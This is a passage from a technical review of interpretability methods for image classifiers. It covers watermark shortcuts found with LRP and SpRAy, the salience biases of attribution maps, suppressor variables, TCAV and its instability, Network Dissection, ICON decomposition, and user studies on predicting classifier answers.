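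In their most telling experiment, they put watermarks in random corners of some zebra photographs and trained a series of networks to tell horses from zebras, each with a different proportion of marked pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence from about 15% onward. Accuracy hardly differed between clean and marked test pictures until the proportion passed 25%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the shortcut below that level. The difference eventually grew to 50 percentage points with more marked pictures, as the network labelled all pictures "zebra" or "horse" according to whether they had a watermark.

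The names were useful here because the watermark could be in any of four corners. According to Hinns and Martens, SpRAy, which groups heat maps by where the highlights fall, would probably split such a watermark into several groups. But they included "watermark" among the twelve names, in place of "neck", only because they had added the watermarks themselves. Someone who didn't suspect a watermark would have had no row for it. The segmentation model can also choose its own segments, but then its confidence thresholds determine whether a faint mark in a corner gets a row.

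## A watermark on horse photographs and what its highlighting proves

Hinns and Martens planted the watermark that they detected with their tables, but the best-known watermark in research on heat maps got into its dataset by accident. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of program that summarises small patches of a greyscale picture as a long list of numbers and adds these up with learned weights. The two classifiers were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

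Lapuschkin and colleagues computed heat maps of the same horse photograph for both classifiers, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backward through the model to the pixels. The network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a similar watermark at the bottom, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had used the collection as a benchmark. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the watermark. They called this a "Clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching people's reactions.

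They then tested this conclusion by editing pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The highlight in the corner of its heat map disappeared, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The network's answer and heat map hardly changed after the same edit. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

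The published edits are individual examples, with no count over the whole collection. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared unedited test pictures with and without a watermark. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger proportion of the horses in pictures with one, while the watermark made little difference for the network.

Another result from the same study shows why comparing unedited pictures is weaker evidence than editing them. Both classifiers also did better on horse pictures that contained a show-jumping hurdle. But the hurdle itself may not have helped the network, because horses photographed from the front in mid-jump also have an unusually tall, narrow outline. The network's heat maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees, not the hurdles.

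### Sorting heat maps into groups

Looking through thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts them into groups. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the scores in each cell.
3. Link each map to the few maps whose numbers are most similar to its own.
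4. Look for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
5. Show the groups to a person, who works out what the maps in each have in common.

The fourth step uses a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. A second matrix, $D$, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The program computes the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

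and the number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are five heat maps, with links among the first three and a link between the last two. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 connected the groups, the second zero would rise to about 0.08, which is still far below 2. Groups in real data are rarely completely separate, so the researcher looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump. (For the photographs, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of $L$, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

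The analysis of the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures produced four groups, which the researchers described as a horse and rider, a watermark in upright pictures, a watermark in wide pictures, and hurdles with other show-jumping scenery. A person would see the watermark as one concept, but it forms two groups here, presumably because shrinking upright and wide pictures to the same square puts it in different cells.

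For the semantic match test, SpRAy automatically collects cases with similar explanations. A person still has to say what these cases share, in a description such as "detects a watermark", and then run the test in the other direction. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", but that is true only of the sorting.

The sorting can still be very useful. Among the neural network's heat maps for aeroplanes, it revealed a group with highlights along the top and bottom edges, which the researchers had missed when checking the maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so their software had filled the missing strips by repeating the outermost pixels. For aeroplanes, these strips were usually plain blue sky.

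The highlighted strips could mean that the network responded to blue, to plainness or to the streaks that repeated pixels leave. To find out which, the researchers made the pictures square in other ways, all of which lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, followed by a random plain colour, and sky blue lowered it much less than either. Both plainness and colour therefore seem to have mattered, which the heat maps alone couldn't have shown.

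Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to find the pictures that contained a spurious feature, in datasets where very few pictures broke the link between that feature and the class. SpRAy struggled with this imbalance and with complex features. They also point out that it can sort scores from a deeper layer instead of pixel scores, which may separate concepts that overlap in the picture, such as background texture and an overall colour cast. But people can't interpret these scores by looking at them, so they would have to work out what each group means from its photographs.

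### Cats, dogs and a logo

The horse watermark became a standard example of what heat maps can reveal. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether a heat map would also highlight a watermark unrelated to the class. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions. In the confounded version, a pale, translucent logo with some text appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each, and in the third version on none. The watermark covered about 12% of the pixels in a picture.

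They trained convolutional networks on each version, using five random divisions of the pictures and five random starting points. They measured how well each network's scores separated dogs from cats using the AUROC, another name for the AUC that Cinà and colleagues used. The confounded networks scored 0.92 on confounded test pictures but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had learned to use the watermark. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test picture.

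Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to every test picture and computed heat maps with and without it. They used five attribution methods:

- Deconvolution, which projects activations back onto the pixels
- Integrated Gradients
- Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP values with gradients
- LRP-ε, a version of LRP that adds a small number to its divisions for stability
- LRP-αβ, a version that passes back positive and negative contributions separately

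Their measure was the relative importance of the watermarked area:

$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean absolute score of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean absolute score of all pixels}}$$

The table gives the results for watermarked cats. A value of 2 means that an average pixel in the watermark got twice as much credit as an average pixel in the picture. The last column is for an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no classifier.

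| Watermarks in training | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| On half of each class | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 | 1.79 |
| None | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 | 1.79 |

Every method highlighted the watermark after every kind of training, most strongly in the networks trained without watermarks. In the same pictures without a watermark, the area where it had been got roughly average credit. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the training was confounded or balanced explained 2% or 3%.

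Clark and colleagues conclude that the main cause is salience, meaning that the methods give more credit to whatever stands out in the test picture. To see which aspect of salience mattered, they reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures contained the same information and the networks learned equally well. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the pale watermark now lowered the credit given to the area it covered. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for two of the three kinds of training, while Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more credit.

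Part of this reversal follows from the formulas. For example, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives little credit to pixels with values near zero, however the network uses them, because they are close to the baseline. These pixels are dark or light depending on whether zero stands for black or white, which is only a convention.

A second experiment altered whole pictures. Clark and colleagues took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles and stored them as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The confounded networks' scores dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced pictures, a much bigger drop than in the watermark experiment.

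They then measured how much of the credit went to the lightness channel. Four of the five methods assigned it more credit in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, however the networks had been trained. This pattern probably doesn't reflect what the networks had learned, because darkening had been exactly as common and as informative as brightening. The fifth method, deconvolution, behaved as one would want. It assigned lightness slightly more credit in both brightened and darkened pictures, but only after confounded training.

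### Pixels that help without being informative

Clark and colleagues also considered suppressor variables, features that contain no information about the class by themselves but help a classifier remove disturbances from other features. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a minimal example with two inputs. The first contains a signal plus a disturbance and the second contains only the disturbance, so subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal.

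In a version with pictures, pixel A lies on the animal and has the value 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. Pixel B lies on the background and is normally 0. A watermark on half the cat pictures and half the dog pictures adds 4 to both pixels.

| Picture | Pixel A | Pixel B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat with watermark | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dog with watermark | 7 | 4 | 3 |

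Pixel B is 0 or 4 equally often for cats and dogs, so it can't be used alone to tell them apart. Pixel A alone is not enough, since any single cutoff misclassifies at least one of the four pictures. But a classifier that computes A − B and answers "dog" when the result is above 2 is always right. For the dog with a watermark, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives A a score of 7 and B a score of −4. In absolute values, B receives over a third of the total score, although it contains no information about the class by itself.

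*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) treats this as an error because it defines an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the class, and pixel B is not. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both this paper and the 2019 study of the horse watermark. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases in which a suppressor has more than twice the weight of the informative feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods that credit suppressors can't settle whether a feature is a confounder, because that requires first telling features associated with the class from those that aren't.

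Requiring statistical association is sensible for checking whether a classifier has found a shortcut to the label, but it's less convincing as a general definition of importance. The classifier in the example really does use pixel B, and a heat map that left B out would misrepresent the calculation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) adds that features can matter jointly even if none of them alone is associated with the class. Suppose pictures belong to the class "match" if two lamps are both on or both off. If each lamp is on half the time in both classes, neither is associated with the class, yet together they determine it completely. Something similar probably holds for many shapes, which depend on how pixels relate to each other.

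Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts from an explanation such as LIME's and measures how each feature varies with the explained score across similar training pictures. In the cat and dog example, the covariance with A − B is 1 for pixel A and 0 for pixel B, so B would get no credit. This helps someone looking for shortcuts, but it hides a pixel the classifier depends on.

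Suppression doesn't explain the results with the logo very well. If it were the main cause, the balanced networks should have highlighted the watermark more than networks trained without one, but they highlighted it less.

### How far the 2026 experiments reach

Clark and colleagues calculated the 3% figure from pictures with and without a watermark together, and the kind of training made little difference in those without one. For watermarked cats alone, LRP-ε averaged 1.97 after confounded training and 1.76 after balanced training. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 0.24 within each group, so the kind of training would account for roughly 16% of the variation. That is not negligible, but it is little help to someone who has one heat map from one network and no balanced network to compare it with.

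The absolute values are a bigger limitation, because they hide whether the watermark counted for or against a class. Delzer and Bender demonstrate this with a network that judges whether people are smiling. The watermark was usually bolder on pictures of smiling people. In one picture of a person who wasn't smiling, the heat map for "not smiling" gave the mouth a positive score and the bold watermark a negative one, which helps explain the network's mistake. With absolute values, both regions would have looked important. The original LRP maps of the horse pictures also distinguished positive from negative scores.

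RIW also compares the watermark with the average pixel, not with the animal, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that in some pictures the cats and dogs may have received as much credit as the watermark, or more. They deliberately used the methods' default settings, because people who don't know what a network has learned have no correct answer to tune the settings towards. They tested only one basic network design in each experiment, with three rounds of convolution.

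The 2019 study contains some evidence against a purely visual explanation. Its neural network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet collection, and its heat map did not highlight the watermark on the horse picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ for that network, with the same settings as Clark and colleagues. SpRAy also found only one main group in the network's horse maps, whereas the watermark formed separate groups in the Fisher vector classifier's maps. The two studies may not conflict, because the horse watermark was small and the logo covered an eighth of the picture. Still, Clark and colleagues' claim that attributions are "largely independent of the actual model" seems too strong.

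Even for a network trained without watermarks, a heat map that highlights the logo could be faithful for that picture. These networks scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half of the pictures had the logo, so the logo evidently interfered with their answers. The heat map would be wrong only if a reader took it to mean that the network had learned during training to associate the logo with dogs. One could check whether the heat maps are faithful by measuring how much the logo changes each network's score and comparing that with its heat map.

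LRP's developers don't seem to have published a direct reply by early December 2026. Müller and Grégoire Montavon, another author of the 2019 study, still use attribution to trace spurious features. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026), which both co-wrote, criticises ordinary heat maps for a different reason: they rely on pixels being meaningful in themselves. The paper's method, DictXAI, first rewrites a picture as a sum of patterns from a dictionary, such as edges of a certain size and angle, and then assigns credit to the patterns. A user can subtract a suspicious pattern from the picture and see how the output changes. This makes the explanation easier to test, but it doesn't show that the underlying attribution methods have stopped favouring whatever stands out.

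### What an edit adds

A highlighted watermark is a good reason to investigate, but by itself it shows only that the explanation method gave those pixels a high score in that picture. The classifier may have learned that the watermark goes with a class, or it may be subtracting the watermark as a disturbance. The explanation method may also be responding to bright pixels and sharp edges.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Evidence that two things occur together doesn't show that changing one would change the other, and a successful intervention supports a claim only about the conditions tested. By that standard, the sports car test is the strongest evidence in the horse study, because the researchers changed only the watermark and the classifier's answer changed to the class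 that their interpretation predicted.

The two-pixel classifier shows that the type of edit matters. Covering pixel B in the picture of the cat with a watermark raises the score from 1 to 5 and changes the answer to "dog", so a deletion test would suggest that the classifier uses the watermark as evidence for cats. But removing the watermark from the whole picture lowers A from 5 to 1 and B from 4 to 0, and the score stays at 1. Adding a watermark to a clean picture of a cat has no effect either. A test of whether a classifier relies on a watermark should therefore add or remove the whole watermark, instead of blanking out whichever pixels the heat map highlights.

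Even the sports car example doesn't show exactly what the Fisher vector classifier was responding to. It might have been the letters, a row of small high-contrast marks, or any fine detail in that corner. Position may well have mattered, because this classifier summarises different areas of the picture separately. Pasting other words into the same corner, or the same watermark at the top of the picture, would help to separate these possibilities.

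## Captions printed on photographs and the measurement of human-chosen concepts

For *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) printed captions at the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Unlike the watermark on the horse pictures, these captions were added deliberately. In one version of the dataset, the caption always matched the picture, so every cab had the word "cab" under it. In other versions, they replaced some or all of the captions with random words such as "rabbit". They trained four networks, each on a version with a different proportion of random captions.

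A network trained on such pictures could recognise a cab by the car, by the caption or by both. To find out which, Kim and colleagues tested the networks on pictures without captions, reasoning that accuracy would stay high only if a network had been using the picture. By this standard, all four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher when the training captions had been less reliable.

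Kim and colleagues call this an approximate ground truth. It is approximate because a network that used both the image and the caption could do well without captions and still depend heavily on them when they were present. Pictures of cabs with the caption "cucumber" would have been a stricter test. The ground truth is most reliable for the network trained on completely random captions, because those captions contained no information about the class.

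### Fifty people reading heat maps

Kim and colleagues then tested whether heat maps would lead people to the same answer. They showed each of 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers heat maps from one of two networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and the other with fully random ones. Each person did six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two attribution methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their heat maps and rated how important the picture and the caption each were to the network on a ten-point scale. They then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

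The participants identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference or rated the less important one higher. They were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right. Whenever one method's heat maps led people to the correct answer, the other method's did not.

The results for cabs are the most informative. With the network trained on reliable captions, participants thought the caption mattered more. With the network trained on random captions, they saw no difference, although the correct answer is clearest in this case. Clark and colleagues' experiments with logos suggest that this may be because printed letters stand out from a photograph.

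### From example pictures to a direction

Kim and colleagues' own method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), starts from a concept instead of a region. The user picks a concept, such as "striped", and collects pictures that show it, along with random pictures for comparison. These needn't come from the network's training data, and in one test 30 pictures per concept from a search engine were enough. (Some later methods construct the vector from text instead.)

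The program runs all these pictures through the network and records the activations in one layer. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

The next step measures whether a small move in that direction would raise the score for a class. If $f(x)$ stands for the layer's activations for picture $x$, and $h$ for the part of the network that turns these activations into the class score, the directional derivative is

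$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Unlike a gradient map, this is a single number for the whole picture. The TCAV score is the proportion of pictures in the class for which this number is positive.

Here is an example with a layer of only two activations. Two striped pictures give the points (4, 3) and (1, 7), and two random pictures give (3, 1) and (0, 5). The line $4a_1 + 3a_2 = 20$ separates them with the widest possible margin, so the concept vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that the later layers compute the score for "zebra" as $5a_1 - a_2^2$. The gradient is then $(5, -2a_2)$, and four photographs of zebras give these results:

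| Zebra photograph | Activations | Gradient | Derivative towards "striped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | (5, −2) | 2.8 |
| B | (5, 2) | (5, −4) | 1.6 |
| C | (7, 3) | (5, −6) | 0.4 |
| D | (8, 5) | (5, −10) | −2.0 |

Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. If the later layers only added up weighted activations, the gradient would be the same for every picture, and the score for any concept vector would be 0 or 1.

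Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value expected for a direction with no consistent effect. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Other researchers compare the scores directly with those of vectors trained on random pictures alone.

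For the captioned photographs, Kim and colleagues made one concept from pictures of each class and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. The TCAV scores agreed with the accuracy tests. The picture concept scored high for cabs in every network, and for cucumbers its score rose as the captions became less reliable.

In two widely used networks, TCAV linked "red" to fire engines and "striped" to zebras, as expected, but also "female" to aprons. In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, TCAV gave a type of aneurysm a fairly high score for mild cases, though doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give this sign less weight, but TCAV provides no way to do that.

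The comparison with heat maps isn't quite fair, because the researchers told TCAV which two concepts to compare and nobody tested whether people understood its scores. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later tested a related kind of explanation, which predicts a network's output from a weighted list of concepts. The results suggest that putting an explanation into words doesn't make it easy to use. The 125 participants ticked the concepts they saw in a picture and guessed which of four classes the network had chosen. With eight concepts, they guessed correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw only example pictures of each class. They recognised 72% of the concepts present when the list had eight, but only 57% when it had 32.

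### Giving names to channels

Researchers can also start with a channel and look for a human concept that matches it, as Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did in *Network Dissection*. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labelled objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, mostly down to the pixel, and a program had added colour names. Their method compares each channel with almost 1,200 of these concepts.

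For each channel $k$, the program finds the activation level that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the channel's map to the size of the picture and marks every pixel above that level. If $M_k$ is the marked area and $L_c$ the area labelled with concept $c$, the overlap score, called intersection over union, is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

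with both sums taken over all pictures labelled for that kind of concept. For example, if a channel marks 50 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 200 and they share 40, the score is 40/210, or 0.19. The channel takes the name of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is above 0.04.

That threshold is lenient. If the marked and labelled areas each contain 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, so over 92% of the marked area can lie outside the labelled area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named channels but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people whether the names described the regions that activated each channel most. Among channels that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the names in the fifth layer of one network, compared with 91% for names written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

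Bau and colleagues used the method to test whether single channels match concepts better than mixtures of channels do. They rotated a layer's 256 channels at random, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones, and undid the rotation in the next layer. The network's outputs stayed the same, but the number of different concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. A network can therefore hold the same information in channels that are much harder to name.

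The name that Network Dissection gives a channel does not show whether the channel affects a particular class. In the example of the grey box, Network Dissection might correctly label one channel "grey" without showing whether the model used that channel to recognise boxes. TCAV measures a vector's influence on a class, but assumes that the vector represents the concept it is labelled with.

### Different examples, different explanations

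Ramaswamy and colleagues tested that assumption by explaining one scene classifier with two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. They trained a vector for each of 32 concepts on each part. The vectors detected their concepts well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Network Dissection was also inconsistent. It gave 60 of 123 channels very different names depending on the collection, including one channel it named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

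The vectors probably disagree partly because, with thousands of activations and only a few hundred pictures, many different boundaries separate the same examples. If several directions detect "dog" equally well, a derivative along one of them is weak evidence about how the network uses that concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing example pictures similar to the network's training data, but acknowledge that few labelled collections exist.

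A concept's vector also depends on the comparison pictures used to train it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained vectors for medical signs in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. When the comparison pictures for both "regular" and "irregular" vessels showed no blood-vessel structures, the two vectors resembled each other more than "regular" resembled any other concept. The vectors apparently reflected the presence of vessels, which the two opposite concepts share. With random comparison pictures this pattern disappeared, but the vectors then detected the medical signs with only 50% to 65% accuracy.

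Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks could use the concepts in these explanations to recognise classes. If a network recognises bathrooms by their toilets, toilets should be easier to learn than bathrooms. They measured learnability with a version of average precision that corrects for how common each item is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than any of the five main concepts in its explanation, which ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet".

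This comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of features that had already been learned. A network could also use a cue for toilets that is too rough to detect them reliably. Still, TCAV relies on the same kind of linear classifier, so a low score is a good reason to distrust the vector. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

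### Vectors that carry more than their label

High accuracy isn't enough either, as Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* with 148 kinds of object. For "horse", they first trained an ordinary concept vector. They then trained a second vector whose only positive examples were pictures without horses that the first vector's classifier had mistaken for horse pictures. On average, the ordinary vectors detected their concepts with 81% accuracy, and the vectors trained without any correct positive examples did so with 74% accuracy.

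The mistakes fail the first check for semantic match because they produce the explanation but don't fit its label. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, which Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take as a sign that ordinary vectors depend heavily on things that only accompany the concept. Some of that similarity comes from how they selected the mistakes, which all lay on the "horse" side of the first vector. The accuracy figures are more troubling because users commonly cite accuracy as evidence that a vector is good. The researchers also propose other measures, such as how well a vector picks out the concept's area in a picture.

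The grey box example shows how such mixing affects TCAV. Suppose we sum each channel's map to get one activation per channel. If the examples of "grey" are round pebbles, which activate only the grey channel, the concept vector is (1, 0). The derivative is the model's weight on the grey channel, which was 1, 0, ½ and 3 for the four models that shared a heat map. But if every grey example is also a square box, the vector is (0.71, 0.71). The derivative is then 0.71 times the sum of the two weights, which is 0.71 for all four models, so TCAV cannot distinguish them any more than the heat map could.

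Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect in a trained network, using artificial pictures of coloured shapes. The class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and shape. When every colour was equally common for every shape, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" had a high score too. The network made no mistakes on striped triangles in the test set, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use redness. But a network could count redness as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise triangles of other colours. Recolouring the triangles and comparing the class scores would show whether this network did so.

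They also found that vectors could depend on position, so one trained on stripes at the left of the picture represented "stripes on the left". Different layers could also give contradictory scores for the same concept. They recommend testing several layers, checking the similarities between related concepts, and mapping where in the picture a vector is strongest.

Another proposed remedy changes how the vector is calculated. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) points out that a boundary that separates two sets well can have a misleading normal, because of disturbances like the one in the earlier example with cats and dogs. If we treat the two pixels in that example as activations and "dog" as the concept, the rule A − B has the normal (1, −1), but the average dog differs from the average cat only in A, by (2, 0). A pattern-based vector follows the difference between the averages, which removes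 the disturbance. It still wouldn't separate grey from square if all the grey examples were boxes, because the averages would differ in both colour and shape.

### Borderline votes

Even with well-chosen examples, TCAV scores can vary from run to run. Suppose a new batch of random pictures turns the vector in the zebra example by less than five degrees, from (0.8, 0.6) to about (0.75, 0.66). The derivative for photograph C changes from 0.4 to −0.2, so the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

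*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, doubling the number of random pictures halves the variance of a concept vector. The TCAV score often doesn't become less variable, because it counts only the signs of derivatives. If a picture's true derivative is zero, the estimated sign is still equally likely to be positive or negative, however precise the vector is. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores.

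Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute this advice. They would use all the pictures for one precise vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

$$\Phi(\alpha S(x))$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha = 1$, the score in the zebra example falls from 0.66 to 0.57 when the vector turns, a much smaller change than before. If the derivatives vary normally from sample to sample, one choice of $\alpha$ leaves the average score over repeated runs unchanged and reduces the score's variance by about a third. Another choice makes each vote equal to the probability that the true derivative is positive. Either choice makes scores more reproducible, but neither corrects the misleading score from a vector that mixes "grey" with "square".

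### Concepts missing from the list

TCAV can test only the concepts a user supplies. Network Dissection has the same limitation, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a channel will score badly if it matches a concept missing from Broden. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, repeats the warning.

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. The method considers all the supplied concepts and the correct class labels together, and measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. If two of them could explain the same variation, the method assigns it to the one with the stronger connection to the layer. Suppose the label "melanoma" alone explains 25% of the variation, the presence of a microscope lens alone explains 5%, and either could explain a further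 30%. If the label has the stronger connection, it gets 55% and the lens gets 5%, leaving 40% unexplained.

To test the method, Rane and colleagues audited a skin-cancer network trained on pictures without such lenses. They added lenses to the audit pictures, gradually strengthening the correlation between lenses and melanoma. A standard linear classifier assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance, and the scores from concept vectors also stayed high. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers. When the researchers trained networks on pictures with lenses, ICON's figure for the final layer rose with the proportion of melanoma pictures that had lenses, up to 43%.

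The rule for shared credit is a convention, as Rane and colleagues say, because the data can't show which of two overlapping concepts a network uses. A real shortcut could therefore lose its credit to a stronger concept that overlaps with it. In simulations with known answers, ICON was more accurate than the best alternatives but still far from exact. Its error in two inner layers was 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the alternatives, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (complete disagreement).

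They therefore recommend checking its findings with separate tests. In a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, ICON attributed the final layer mainly to sex. After the network was retrained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, its accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The unexplained share can be a sign that the list of concepts is inadequate. In a network that estimated people's ages from brain scans, age explained about 77% of the variation in the output, and 30 other concepts together explained less than 1%. The remaining 22% or so might come from unlisted concepts, or from listed concepts that the network represents in a way a linear method can't capture. Users can't tell from ICON which explanation is right or what is missing, which is one reason other researchers look for concepts inside the network without supplying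 examples first.

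## Huskies, wolves and the discovery of concepts inside the model

Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, deliberately trained a bad classifier. In their training photographs, only the wolves had snow in the background, so the classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow. Fewer people trusted the classifier after seeing heat maps of its decisions.

That is a good result, but people can distrust a classifier without knowing what is wrong with it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) set a harder test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They reasoned that people who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new pictures, including the wrong ones.

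### Predicting a classifier's answers

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks, about 240 per task. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some groups saw heat maps from one of six attribution methods beside the study pictures, and one group saw no explanation. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, which a program had computed without using the classifier. Nobody saw heat maps for the new pictures, because a map can reveal the classifier's answer without explaining it.

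The first task used huskies and wolves, with a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges but not in overall shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a standard network often confuses. In both animal tasks the classifier misclassified half of the pictures, so a participant who named the animal correctly each time would predict the classifier's answer only half of the time.

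The researchers' measure, utility, is the accuracy of people who studied with explanations divided by the accuracy of people who studied without them. The table gives the accuracies themselves, averaged over the three rounds. (Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.)

| Shown with the study pictures | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
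| Eye-catching areas (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

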